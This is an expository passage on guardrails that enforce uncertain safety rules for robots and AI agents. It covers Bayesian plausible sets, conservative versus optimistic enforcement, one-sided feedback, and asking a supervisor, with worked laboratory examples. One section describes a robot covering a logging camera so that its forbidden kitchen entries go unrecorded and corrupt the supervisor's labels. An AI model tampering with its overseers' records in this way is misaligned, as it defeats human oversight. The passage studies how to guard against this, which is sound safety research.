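The theorem gives no way to tell when that point has been reached. For safety rules, it also adds nothing to conservative enforcement. A rule either forbids an action or permits it, so its harm probability is 1 or 0, and the product is above zero only for candidates that forbid the action. The guardrail therefore rejects an action if even one candidate with a positive posterior forbids it.

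### Why the true theory stays plausible

Feedback is rarely independent, since a supervisor may choose which run to judge next based on the last one. For dependent data, a theory assigns probabilities to whole sequences, in which each observation may depend on all the earlier ones. The posterior probability of the true theory may then never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall very far.

The proof follows the inverse of that posterior. Let *w* be the current posterior of the true theory, *p*(*z*) the probability that it gives to the next observation *z*, and *m*(*z*) the average of all the theories' probabilities for *z*, weighted by their posteriors. By Bayes' rule, the new posterior is *w p*(*z*)/*m*(*z*), so its inverse is *m*(*z*)/(*w p*(*z*)). Since the true theory generates the observations, the expected inverse is

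Σ *p*(*z*) × *m*(*z*)/(*w p*(*z*)) = Σ *m*(*z*)/*w* ≤ 1/*w*,

where the sums run over the observations that are possible under the true theory. The inverse posterior therefore never rises on average, which makes it a *supermartingale*.

Suppose that H1 is the true rule, that the supervisor judges the run "pick up, put down, wash, enter", and that each label has an independent 5% chance of being wrong. H1 starts with a probability of 0.2, the inverse of which is 5. A correct "unsafe" label raises the probability to about 0.83, with an inverse of 1.21. A mistaken "safe" label lowers it to 0.013, with an inverse of 77. The average inverse after the label is 0.95 × 1.21 + 0.05 × 77 = 5, the same as before.

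If such a quantity is never negative and starts at *W*, Ville's inequality limits its probability of ever reaching a level λ to at most *W*/λ. Bengio and colleagues compare the quantity to a share whose price never rises on average. A buyer cannot have a better than one in twenty chance of multiplying the investment by twenty, since a better chance would make the share profitable on average. Applying the inequality to the inverse posterior shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior. With δ = 0.05, H1's posterior would stay at or above 0.01 with a probability of at least 95%, however many labels the supervisor gave.

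This bound is often pessimistic. If the supervisor keeps judging runs of this kind, H1 falls below 0.01 only if wrong labels at some point outnumber correct ones by two, which has a probability of (0.05/0.95)², or about 0.3%. In general, though, the bound cannot be much improved. Suppose the true theory gives a particular first observation a probability of δ, a rival theory gives it a probability of 1, and every later observation is a fair coin toss under both. If the true theory's prior is small, then with probability δ the first observation lowers its posterior to roughly δ times its prior, and later observations cannot raise it again.

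### The plausible set

To turn this into a bound on harm, the guardrail ranks the theories by posterior and forms a *plausible set*. A theory is in the set if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is below δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is in the set at every step. In that case, the highest harm probability that any theory in the set assigns to an action is always at least as high as the action's true harm probability.

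For any α above zero, the set is finite. For example, if the leading theory has a posterior of 0.5 and α is 0.01, the set has at most 69 members.

In the laboratory, H2, H3 and H1 have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With α = 0.25, H2 stays because it ranks first. H3 stays because 0.3 is more than a quarter of 0.8. H1 drops out because 0.2 is less than a quarter of 1. The other values of α give these results:

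| α | Plausible set | Entries allowed after a pick-up |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | H1, H2, H3 | None |
| Above 0.2, up to 0.375 | H2, H3 | Empty-handed and washed |
| Above 0.375 | H2 | Any entry after washing |

The limit *C* has no effect here, because the bound for each entry is either 0 or 1. With α = 0.25, the bound for entering empty-handed and washed is 0, although doing so has a 0.2 probability of breaking the true rule.

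If H1 is true, the guarantee at δ = 0.05 requires α to be below 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, and the set still contains H1 when α is that small. If H2 or H3 is true, α must be below 0.025 or 0.015, respectively. The designer doesn't know which case applies, so α has to be below 0.01. The smallest α that would open the kitchen is more than twenty times that limit.

### Choosing the threshold

If α is small enough to protect every candidate, the method always starts by keeping all of them, because the posteriors equal the priors until informative feedback arrives. Before then, the method is the same as conservative enforcement, and it becomes more permissive only as evidence accumulates.

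Suppose α is 0.0099, H1 is false, and the supervisor labels "pick up, put down, wash, enter" as safe, still with a 5% error rate. After one label, H1 has a probability of 0.013, so it stays in the set. A second such label lowers the probability to 0.0007, so H1 drops out and the robot may enter once it has put the chemical down and washed. This gives a reasoned way to decide how small a probability an enforcer may ignore when labels can be wrong.

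Larger values of α can discard much more of the posterior than their size suggests. In the building with ten doors and ten equally probable rules, α = 0.25 leaves four rules in the plausible set, chosen by an arbitrary tie-break. The guardrail leaves the other six doors open, and the forbidden door is among them with probability 0.6. By contrast, the chance-constrained criterion and the pessimistic agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) keep theories until they cover a chosen share of the posterior, such as 95%, which limits how much probability they ignore.

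Very small priors cause a different problem. If each extra bit in a rule's description halves its prior, protecting a rule with a prior of 2⁻⁴⁰ requires an α below about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. A learner that draws 10,000 sample formulas from the posterior would almost certainly miss any candidate near that threshold. With infinitely many candidates there is no smallest prior, so every choice of α leaves some unprotected.

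The result about the inverse posterior also supports a cutoff that does not use α. The enforcer could discard any candidate whose posterior falls below δ times its prior. This protects every candidate equally, but the remaining set may be infinite, and the enforcer would need a way to search it.

### When the theories are rules

The theorems are about theories of the world, and the observations are whatever the agent sees. When the safety rule is uncertain but the environment is known, a theory consists of a rule and a model of the supervisor, and the relevant observations are the supervisor's labels.

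This matters most for the assumption that the theories predict different observations. In a laboratory with no sink and no shelf, H1, H2 and H3 predict the same labels, so the posterior never converges. The theorem for independent data therefore does not apply, but the theorem for dependent data does. H1's posterior probability stays at 0.2, and a small α keeps H1 in the set. The bound still holds when the robot moves to a laboratory with a sink and a shelf.

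The guardrail also differs in assessing one action at a time. If it checks only for immediate violations, it lets the robot onto the conveyor belt and then rejects both exits. Building a conservative shield for the plausible set, including the backward computation, fixes this.

Such a shield can have a guarantee that covers the robot's whole working life. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rule never leaves the plausible set, so the enforcer can permanently discard any candidate that does. The set then only shrinks, and no candidate can rejoin it after the robot has broken that candidate. If the run starts in the winning region and the model of the environment is right, the probability that the robot ever breaks the true rule is at most δ, however many labels arrive. If every candidate is eventually discarded, the list of candidates or the model of the supervisor is probably wrong.

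### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on a *bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average rewards are unknown. There were ten arms, and the agent knew which of ten features each arm had. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features counted. An arm's average reward was the number of its features that counted, and each actual reward varied randomly around that average. The agent started by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and updated their probabilities after every reward.

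If a reward exceeded a fixed limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The limit was roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so the arms that paid best were also the most dangerous. Episodes lasted at most 25 steps, and ended early if a guardrail rejected every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails and several values of *C*:

- The *cheating* guardrail used the harm probability under the true hidden list. It had almost no deaths when *C* was small.
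- The *posterior predictive* guardrail used the average harm probability. It had no deaths at small *C* but many at larger *C*, and generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.
- The guardrail for independent data was very cautious, even though the data were not independent.
- The guardrail based on the plausible set changed greatly with α. Near 0 it rejected almost everything, so both deaths and rewards were low. Near 1 it rejected little and deaths were frequent. The extra risk raised the reward up to a point, but at *C* = 0.1 early deaths eventually began to reduce it.

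At intermediate values of α, the plausible set did about as well as the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer the plausible set in that range. The theorem gives no reason either, because each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024. A 95% guarantee therefore requires an α below about 0.00005, and for α above 0.001 the theorem guarantees nothing.

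In another test, an agent chose arms at random with no guardrail and no explosions. When α was large, the highest estimate in the plausible set exceeded the true harm probability much more often than the theorem requires. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, this estimate was usually too low. The overestimates were mostly for less dangerous actions, where they are least useful.

Even the cheating guardrail had many deaths at *C* = 0.1, because twenty-five actions that each carry a 10% risk of explosion have a combined risk of 1 − 0.9²⁵ ≈ 93%. With deterministic rules in a known environment, the only risk is that the true rule is no longer in the plausible set, and that risk does not build up with each action.

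### How much the premises matter

The guarantee requires the true theory to have a positive prior, so it doesn't apply if the true rule is not a candidate. More data may not help in that case. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a learner that considers only two biased ones, such as coins with a 70% and a 30% chance of heads. As the tosses continue, the learner becomes almost certain of one bias, then of the other, and keeps switching forever. For independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth. But a theory can predict labels well and still permit a harmful action that the true rule forbids.

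The restriction to countably many theories is a minor limitation for automata, because there are only countably many finite automata. It matters more for rules with continuous quantities, such as a minimum distance from pedestrians. Every exact distance then has a prior of zero, so the designer has to round to a finite grid or use a different theorem. The same applies to the supervisor's error rate.

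An exact posterior is much harder to obtain. Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes its experiments as toy settings in which exact calculation is possible. For larger problems, the paper suggests training a neural network to estimate the posterior, but it leaves open how to correct for the network's errors and how to stop an agent from exploiting them. It adds that the plausible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior, and that finding the set's most cautious member requires a search while the agent waits.

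Tests of current language models show how large the errors might be. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for the probability of an event directly, then for the probabilities of its possible hidden causes and of the event given each cause. By the law of total probability, the direct answer should equal the average of the event's probabilities given each cause, weighted by how probable each cause is. For OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the two differed by less than two percentage points on average. Three other models had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

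Consistent answers can still be wrong, and even GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were off by an average of 0.34 in log-odds, a factor of about 1.4 in the odds. Many of the questions gave their evidence only in words such as "usually", and the models did far better when the text stated every number. But an error of that size could matter at the edge of the plausible set. If H1 is true and one mistaken label has lowered its posterior probability to 0.013, a learner that underestimates it by a factor of 1.4 gets about 0.0093. With α = 0.0099, the enforcer would then discard the true rule after one mistake instead of two, and the chance of ever discarding it would rise from 0.3% to 5.3%, just over the promised 5%. If the learner never underestimates the posterior of the true theory by more than a factor *k*, dividing α by *k* restores the guarantee but makes the enforcer more cautious.

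### Over-caution

Bengio and colleagues concede that their method does not limit unnecessary caution. A simple theory may fit the data, however much there is, and still predict harm from a harmless action. H1 is such a theory as long as the supervisor labels only runs like the original two. The researchers suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour, which would help here if the mentor showed the robot washing, putting the chemical down and then entering.

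They also point out that a complete theory of the world may be too large to use in these calculations. They would like bounds that work with partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong before a risky decision. A safety rule is already partial, since it describes what the supervisor forbids and leaves the rest of the world to a separate model. Another open problem is how to turn a natural-language description of harm into a distribution over formal interpretations. H1, H2 and H3 could be interpretations of an instruction not to contaminate the kitchen.

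### Tampering with the record of harm

Suppose the supervisor labels runs from an automatic log, and the robot could cover the camera at the kitchen door. Every label might then fit both the theory that the supervisor forbids all contaminated entries and the theory that the supervisor forbids only those that appear in the log. While the camera works, both theories predict the same labels, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its prior value.

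If the robot covers the camera and enters, the log doesn't record the entry and the supervisor labels the run safe. That label raises the probability of the theory about logged entries and lowers the probability of the correct theory, perhaps by a lot. More labels from the faulty log would lower it further.

An average could give the correct theory too little weight to prevent this. With a small enough α, however, the plausible set very probably contains both theories until the record first fails. If covering the camera is also harm under the correct theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. The protection depends on blocking that attempt, because once the camera is covered, the observations no longer come from the process the correct theory describes.

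### Later work returns to averages

More recent proposals by some of the same researchers mostly average over theories instead of using the worst plausible one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a system that makes predictions without pursuing goals and could act as a guardrail for other AI systems. It would reject an action if it estimated that the probability of harm was above a threshold. When only some interpretations of a policy suggest harm, it could point to the safest option.

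*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines a guardrail that compares the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it abstains. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too much. The posterior includes different interpretations of "harm", so an interpretation under which the answer is harmful raises the estimate.

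Using log-odds gives improbable candidates more influence than a plain average would. Suppose the laboratory enforcer applied this test to entering the kitchen empty-handed and washed, and treated the risk of waiting as 0.001 to avoid an infinite result. If H1 has probability 0.2, entering raises the log-odds by 5.5. If H1 has probability 0.013, entering still raises them by 2.6, which multiplies the odds by 13. The test is more lenient when the risk is already high, since an increase from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.4 to the log-odds.

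The test still does not bound harm under the true theory. The main theorem of *Safety from Honesty* limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, with danger measured by the ideal posterior. The theorem does not guarantee that this posterior recognises the relevant hazards, and the framework still requires the candidate models to include a correct one. The designer must separately check that many individually acceptable answers do not add up to an unacceptable risk.

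*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that is cautious because it considers a large loss possible. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward of −*L*, where *L* is large. Once the agent has been getting high rewards, it has little to gain from an unfamiliar plan and much to lose, so it avoids the plan without searching for a worst theory. When its expected value falls too low, it hands control to a trusted mentor. The method still assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models.

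Suppose the laboratory robot averages over the candidates, with a permitted entry worth 1 and a forbidden one worth −100. Entering empty-handed and washed is then worthwhile only if the probability of H1 is below 1/101, or about 0.0099, so the penalty acts much like a plausible set with α = 0.01. But the two approaches disagree if twenty candidates with a probability of 0.005 each forbid an action and one candidate with the remaining 0.9 permits it. With α = 0.01, the plausible set drops all twenty and the guardrail allows the action. The average counts their combined probability of 0.1, and with a penalty of 100 the robot rejects the action.

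## Optimistic enforcement: blocking only what every candidate forbids

An enforcer that obeys every candidate rule can block harmless actions forever. *Optimistic enforcement* instead blocks an action only if every candidate forbids it. Like conservative enforcement, it needs no probabilities. In the laboratory example, it stops an unwashed robot from carrying a chemical into the kitchen, because H1, H2 and H3 all forbid that. It allows the three kinds of entry that only some of them forbid.

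### The mirror-image guarantee

Optimistic enforcement guarantees that the enforcer never blocks acceptable behaviour, whereas conservative enforcement guarantees that the robot never breaks the true rule. If the true rule is a candidate and permits an action, at least one candidate permits it, so the enforcer allows it.

Leaving the true rule out of the set can make an optimistic enforcer block permitted actions only if that rule permits something that all the candidates forbid. H4, the rule that also protects the chemicals from food, forbids everything that H2 forbids. So if the supervisor had H4 in mind, an optimistic enforcer with H1, H2 and H3 would never wrongly block the robot, but it would allow many violations of H4.

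A single far-fetched lax candidate can make an optimistic enforcer block nothing, just as a far-fetched strict one can make a conservative enforcer block nearly everything. The candidate "anything goes" was eliminated only because the supervisor labelled a run unsafe. If all the feedback had been demonstrations or "safe" labels, "anything goes" would still fit, and the enforcer would block nothing. If labels can be wrong, even an "unsafe" label doesn't eliminate "anything goes", so the enforcer still blocks nothing unless the designer discards improbable candidates.

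### Whole runs or single steps

In the *per-run* version, the run as a whole must satisfy at least one candidate. For finitely many candidates, this gives the same shield as limiting the violated mass to just below 1.

If there are infinitely many candidates, optimistic enforcement may never block anything. For example, suppose the candidates are "enter at most once", "enter at most twice", and so on. However many times the robot enters, some candidate still accepts the run.

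In the *per-step* version, at least one candidate must permit each step, but it can be a different candidate each time. The enforcer ignores earlier violations by returning a violated automaton to its state before the violation.

The robot may therefore enter once while carrying and washed, which H2 permits, and again later while empty-handed and unwashed, which H3 permits. Together, the two entries break all three rules. The per-run enforcer blocks the second entry.

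A third approach is to commit to the most likely rule, which here is H2:

| State of the robot on entering | Per-step optimism | Per-run optimism | Most likely rule (H2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying, unwashed | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| Empty-handed, unwashed | allows | allows unless the run has broken H3 | blocks |
| Carrying, washed | allows | allows unless the run has broken H2 | allows |
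| Empty-handed, washed | allows | allows | allows |

The per-run version can end up enforcing the wrong rule, because it enforces whichever candidate the robot has not yet broken. Suppose H3 is the true rule, and the robot breaks it by entering washed but carrying a chemical, and nobody notices. From then on, the per-run version enforces H2. It blocks empty-handed, unwashed entries, which the supervisor would accept, and lets the robot repeat the entry that the supervisor forbids. The guarantee against wrongful blocks therefore lasts only until the robot first breaks the true rule. The per-step version keeps that guarantee throughout the run, but it allows runs that are certain to have broken the true rule.

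A per-run shield can also allow actions that no candidate's own shield would allow. Suppose a conveyor belt sends the robot left or right at random, and one candidate forbids the left exit while the other forbids the right. Each candidate's own shield blocks the robot from stepping onto the belt. The per-run shield allows it, because the run will satisfy one of the two candidates whichever way the belt sends the robot. A designer can prevent this by also allowing an action only if the shield of at least one unbroken candidate allows it.

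Heck and colleagues prove a related result about limits on total risk. Their optimistic shield allows exactly the choices that at least one saturated shield allows. Here, "optimistic" refers to an assumption about the agent, not about the rule. An agent can exceed the limit by combining permissions from several saturated shields, just as the laboratory robot can break every rule by using permissions from H2 and H3 in turn.

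Committing to H2 gives neither guarantee. If H3 is true, the enforcer blocks acceptable entries and allows forbidden ones. Similarly, the table-setting agent that trusted the most probable formula often broke the true rule. Still, a robot that follows H2 has at most a 0.5 probability of breaking the true rule, compared with up to 0.7 under per-run optimism and up to 1 under per-step optimism.

### How many violations it takes to find the rule

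Optimism has a further advantage if someone reports the violations, because each report narrows the candidate set. Suppose the true rule is one of *n* candidates, the supervisor immediately and truthfully reports every violation, and a new run starts after each report. Then the robot breaks the true rule at most *n* − 1 times:

1. The enforcer allows an action only if at least one remaining candidate accepts the run so far, including that action.
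2. If the action breaks the true rule, the supervisor's report shows that this candidate is wrong, and the candidate leaves the set.
3. The true rule agrees with every report, so it never leaves. Only *n* − 1 candidates can leave, and each violation removes at least one.

In the laboratory, the limit is two. Suppose H1 is true. The robot enters washed and carrying something, and the first report eliminates H2. It then enters unwashed and empty-handed, and the second report eliminates H3.

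Whether a robot comes near the limit on violations depends on how the candidates overlap. If ten candidates each forbid a different one of ten doors, the first violation identifies the true rule, because the other nine candidates permitted that door. If each candidate instead permits only one door, a different one for each, a violation eliminates only the candidate that permitted the door the robot used, and the robot may commit nine violations before it finds the right door. With a million candidates, the limit is 999,999 violations, which is too high to be reassuring in practice.

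Majority voting has a much lower limit on mistakes. The enforcer does whatever most of the remaining candidates recommend, so each mistake rules out at least half of them, and it can make at most log₂ *n* mistakes, or 19 for a million candidates. But these mistakes include wrongful blocks as well as violations, and the limit holds only if somebody tells the enforcer about both.

### Blocked actions produce no feedback

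People seldom notice a wrongful block. Suppose the laboratory uses majority voting and H2 is the true rule. The robot has washed but is still carrying a chemical when it reaches the kitchen door. H2 allows it to enter, but H1 and H3 forbid it, so the robot stays outside. No violation occurs, and because the robot never entered, the supervisor has nothing to label. The vote will stay the same unless another run eliminates H1 or H3.

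A permissive enforcer finds out that an action is unsafe by allowing it, while a restrictive one may never find out that an action it blocked was safe. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, by Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, introduced a formal version of this problem, in which a learner accepts or rejects a series of items and finds out whether it was right only about those it accepts. The name comes from having to bite an apple to know whether it is good.

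One-sided feedback makes some rules harder to learn. If some candidate is exactly right and the learner finds out about every mistake, the number of mistakes it makes over *T* trials either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to *T*. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) proves that one-sided feedback adds a third possibility, growth in proportion to √*T*. A finite set of *n* candidates still has a fixed limit, because the optimistic enforcer makes at most *n* − 1 mistakes.

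A building with endlessly many doors, only one of which the robot may use, illustrates the third case. With full feedback, the enforcer can block every door until someone tells it that a block was wrong, so it makes only one mistake. With one-sided feedback, it has to risk letting the robot through untested doors. Suppose it does so with probability *p* each time the robot reaches one. Over *T* visits, the expected number of violations is at most *pT*. The expected number of wrongful blocks at the right door, before the enforcer first lets the robot through, is less than 1/*p*. Setting *p* = 1/√*T* minimizes the sum of these two bounds and keeps the expected total below 2√*T*. For 10,000 visits, *p* would be 1%, and the expected numbers of violations and wrongful blocks would each be at most 100.

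Nearly all the early methods for this problem used randomness. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) gives a widely applicable method that does not. Up to a constant factor, it makes at most √(*L T* log *T*) mistakes, where *L* is the number of mistakes an opponent could force on the best deterministic learner with full feedback. For *n* candidates, *L* is at most log₂ *n*. These results weight violations and wrongful blocks equally, which few designers of safety rules would accept.

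The number of violations also depends on the order of the cases, and *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies learners that can choose this order. In the laboratory, the robot could first enter empty-handed and washed. If H1 is true, this is a violation, and the supervisor's report eliminates both H2 and H3. Otherwise the supervisor makes no report, which eliminates H1, and one more experiment distinguishes H2 from H3. With this order, the robot commits at most one violation instead of two.

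The same asymmetry appears when the rule is known and the environment is not. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate an environment's transition probabilities while an agent trains, and regularly recompute the agent's shield. Suppose an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. Their "robust" shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action. Their "optimistic" shield, which is optimistic about the environment rather than the rule, uses the lower figure and allows it.

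The researchers found that a robust shield could prevent the agent from ever exploring large areas, even safe ones, because it treated insufficient data the same way as known danger. Robust shields also did not always produce safer final behaviour. In a simulation of avoiding another aircraft, the agent settled early on an imperfect route that looked relatively safe only because the agent had explored the alternatives less, and the shield then kept it there. To address this, the researchers had the agent choose 5% of its steps at random from all the available actions, including those the shield would have blocked.

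### Enforcing one estimate and correcting it

Some methods apply a single best-fitting rule, let the agent act, collect labels on what it did and revise the rule. *Joint Learning of Policy with Unknown Temporal Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2023) did this for agents moving around small grids, with rules written as formulas in signal temporal logic. Starting from 1,000 labelled random paths, an evolutionary search found a formula that separated the good paths from the bad. An agent then trained to satisfy the formula, and new labels on its runs went back into the search.

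Between the first batch and the last, the share of runs labelled unsafe fell from 73.2% to 1.2% on a 6 × 6 grid, from 86.7% to 4.3% on an 8 × 8 grid, and from 91.4% to 11.1% on a 10 × 10 grid. But a run also had to reach its goal to count as safe, and the agent did not know at first where the goal was, so part of the improvement may have come from finding the goal.

Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, used harder simulated tasks and far fewer initial examples. The designer supplies a formula with missing numbers, such as "never go further left than *a* or further right than *b*", along with ten safe runs and ten unsafe ones. Each round then has four steps:

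1. A search fills in the numbers so as to minimise the average of two error rates, the share of safe runs that the formula rejects and the share of unsafe runs that it accepts.
2. The agent trains to earn reward, with a penalty for breaking the formula.
3. The labeller judges 50 runs of the trained agent.
4. The process stops if enough of these runs are safe. Otherwise they join the examples and another round begins.

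The required share was 90% in two tasks and 75% in the one with many hazards. The researchers compared the result with training under no rule and with training under the true rule:

| Task | Missing numbers | Average rounds | Violations per episode, no rule | Learned rule | True rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling between two boundaries | 2 | 9 | 390.3 | 8.39 | 1.41 |
| Reaching goals among eight hazards | 16 | 17 | 48.8 | 24.3 | 4.9 |
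| Running under a speed limit | 1 | 6 | 957.6 | 0.62 | 1.67 |

The learned rules removed most of the violations in two tasks and about half in the other. Yifru and Baheri write that two of the three tasks reached zero violations per episode by the end of training, but the average over three training runs is above zero in every task. They acknowledge that the method does not guarantee a safe agent. The stopping condition itself allows up to one in ten runs to be unsafe in two tasks and up to one in four in the other.

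The remaining errors in the boundary task fit the pattern of one-sided feedback. The true boundaries were at −1.20 and 1.0, and the learned ones at −0.93 and 1.064. The learned rule was too lax on the right, where an agent using the extra space would commit a violation and get an "unsafe" label. On the left it was too strict, so an agent that obeyed it would never enter the strip between −1.20 and −0.93 and would never get a label showing that the strip was safe. The error on the left was about four times as large. This is only one pair of numbers, though, and lax errors can also persist, as in the running task, where the learned speed limit stayed about 4% too high.

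In both studies, a program that knew the true rule supplied the labels after the initial examples, so those labels were free of mistakes and unaffected by fatigue. Counting the initial examples, a human would have had to label about 470 runs for the boundary task, 870 for the hazards and 320 for the speed limit. The experiments do not show how well the method would work with human labeling errors.

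### When a mistake cannot be repaired

The limit of *n* − 1 violations is reassuring only if the robot and everyone around it can survive that many. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) argue that optimism relies on later gains making up for early mistakes, and that they can't when one action can do irreparable damage. For example, a self-driving car cannot make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards.

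In their model, an agent receives a series of inputs and each time either abstains, which is worth 0, or commits to a policy it learned earlier. Committing is worth at most 1, but its value can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well on familiar inputs, which lie near the origin, and its value changes by at most *L* per unit of distance between inputs. *Regret* is how much less the agent earns than it would have earned by always choosing correctly.

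The paper's first theorem concerns inputs that are occasionally so extreme that their average distance from the origin is infinite. If committing at distance *d* is worth 1 − *Ld*, an agent that always commits on the first round, as standard algorithms do to try everything once, has infinite expected regret from that one action.

The second theorem shows that even a cautious agent can't always keep its expected regret low. Suppose the agent faces *T* inputs, all at distance *T*. Committing either always gains 1 or always loses *LT* − 1, and the agent can find out which only by committing. If the two cases are equally likely, its expected regret is at least (*LT* − 1)/2 if it ever commits and *T*/2 if it never does. Both grow linearly with *T*, so no strategy does well on average as *T* increases.

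Liaw and Plaut's algorithm handles the cases in between. It always abstains outside a ball of radius ln *T* around the origin. Inside the ball, it divides the space into small cells and commits in each cell until the rewards show that committing there is harmful. It is therefore still optimistic, but only where a mistake can reduce the reward by no more than about *L* ln *T*. Abstaining provides no information, so the algorithm never learns whether its policy would have worked outside the ball.

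For inputs drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the average regret per round falls to zero as *T* grows, but it can fall very slowly if extreme inputs are common or each input has many dimensions. In simulations of up to 500,000 rounds, a standard optimistic algorithm did well when extreme inputs were rare, but very badly when they were common and committing on them was harmful. In the latter case, the cautious algorithm learned where to commit.

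The argument against optimism applies directly to safety rules, but the remedy is harder to apply because it requires similar situations to have similar outcomes, and a single wash can turn a forbidden entry into a permitted one. Liaw and Plaut also note that no loss in their model is absolutely irreparable, since a long enough future could outweigh any finite loss. Related work such as *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) instead lets the agent consult a mentor in unfamiliar situations.

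Other researchers limit the total violation. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, study an agent that observes the costs of its actions and must keep its expected cost per episode below a limit. Their first algorithm chooses from an optimistic set, which contains every policy that might still respect the limit. With high probability, this set always includes the policies that do respect the limit and shrinks towards them. The total excess cost grows roughly as √*T* over *T* episodes, so the average excess per episode approaches zero.

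To respect the limit in every episode, the second algorithm requires a known policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit. It chooses at random between this policy and the optimistic one. The known policy leaves some of the allowance unused, so the algorithm can explore while keeping its expected cost within the limit. A rule that tolerates no violations sets the limit at zero, and no policy can have an expected cost below that. Even waiting outside the kitchen has an expected cost of exactly zero, so this method cannot make optimistic exploration safe in the laboratory.

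In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Wachi and Sui (2020) give an exploring robot, such as a Mars rover, a pessimistic and an optimistic set of states. The optimistic set contains every state with any chance of being safe, but the robot may enter only states in the pessimistic set. Measurements it takes there can show that neighbouring states are safe too. As with the drone in the maze, this works because the robot can learn about a place before entering it.

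### Where optimism is defensible

If people can undo the harm, the choice depends on how that harm compares with the inconvenience of wrongful blocks. Suppose each forbidden entry to the kitchen requires an hour of cleaning, and each wrongful block sends the robot on a five-minute detour. With three candidates and complete reporting, optimistic enforcement leads to at most two hours of cleaning in total. Conservative enforcement never requires cleaning, but its detours can continue indefinitely, and 24 of them take two hours. If a forbidden entry could poison someone, avoiding any realistic number of detours wouldn't justify the risk.

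The number of violations also depends on how reliably the supervisor reports them. If the supervisor notices only one violation in ten, the expected number in the laboratory can rise from two to twenty. The outcome can be worse if the enforcer treats silence as approval. Suppose H1 is true, the robot enters empty-handed and washed, and nobody notices the violation. The enforcer then eliminates H1, the only correct candidate, and the limit on violations no longer applies.

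Violations do little harm in rehearsal. A simulated robot can enter a simulated kitchen in every way the candidate rules disagree about while a supervisor labels the runs, and a real robot can practise with coloured water instead of the chemical. Yifru and Baheri's agents made all their mistakes in simulation. The rehearsal has to include the situations where the candidates disagree, so the practice laboratory needs both a sink and a shelf.

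Optimistic enforcement also suits rules of convenience, such as keeping out of the kitchen at lunchtime. A robot that breaks this rule does little harm, and the people it annoys will probably complain at once, so the feedback is reliable. Food contamination is harder to notice, and people may eat the food before anyone reports it.

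## Using disagreement to decide when to ask

When the candidates disagree, conservative enforcement may block the robot forever, and optimistic enforcement may let it break the rule. If the enforcer can reach the supervisor, it can ask instead.

### Allow, block or ask

Whenever the robot proposes an action, the enforcer checks it against each remaining candidate:

- If every candidate permits the action, the enforcer allows it.
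- If every candidate forbids the action, the enforcer blocks it.
- If some permit it and others forbid it, the enforcer asks the supervisor and discards every candidate that contradicts the answer.

With H1, H2 and H3 all in the set, three kinds of entry to the kitchen lead to a question:

| State of the robot on entering | Verdict | Candidates left after "yes" | Candidates left after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
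| Has touched nothing (CCC) | allow | | |
| Carrying, unwashed (AAA) | block | | |
| Empty-handed, unwashed (AAC) | ask | H3 | H1, H2 |
| Carrying, washed (ACA) | ask | H2 | H1, H3 |
| Empty-handed, washed (ACC) | ask | H2, H3 | H1 |

One answer can settle several kinds of entry. If the supervisor says "no" to an empty-handed, washed robot, only H1 remains, and from then on the enforcer blocks every entry that follows a pick-up, without asking again.

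*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) analyses this procedure for any finite list of hypotheses. The learner must never give a wrong answer, but it may say "I don't know" and then be shown the right one. If the supervisor is truthful and the true rule is one of *n* candidates, the enforcer asks at most *n* − 1 questions. The proof is nearly the same as the one for the limit on violations under optimistic enforcement. The enforcer asks only when the candidates disagree, so each answer eliminates at least one of them and never eliminates the true rule.

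The robot also never breaks the true rule, because it takes only actions that every remaining candidate permits. It asks at most *n* − 1 questions, which is two in the laboratory, instead of risking the *n* − 1 violations that optimistic enforcement might commit.

Li and colleagues illustrate the bound with a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a second patron is there to keep the peace. With ten patrons there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the owner can learn to predict fights with at most 89 questions. The bound holds even if an opponent chooses the order of the cases, which matters for a robot because its own behaviour affects which cases it meets next.

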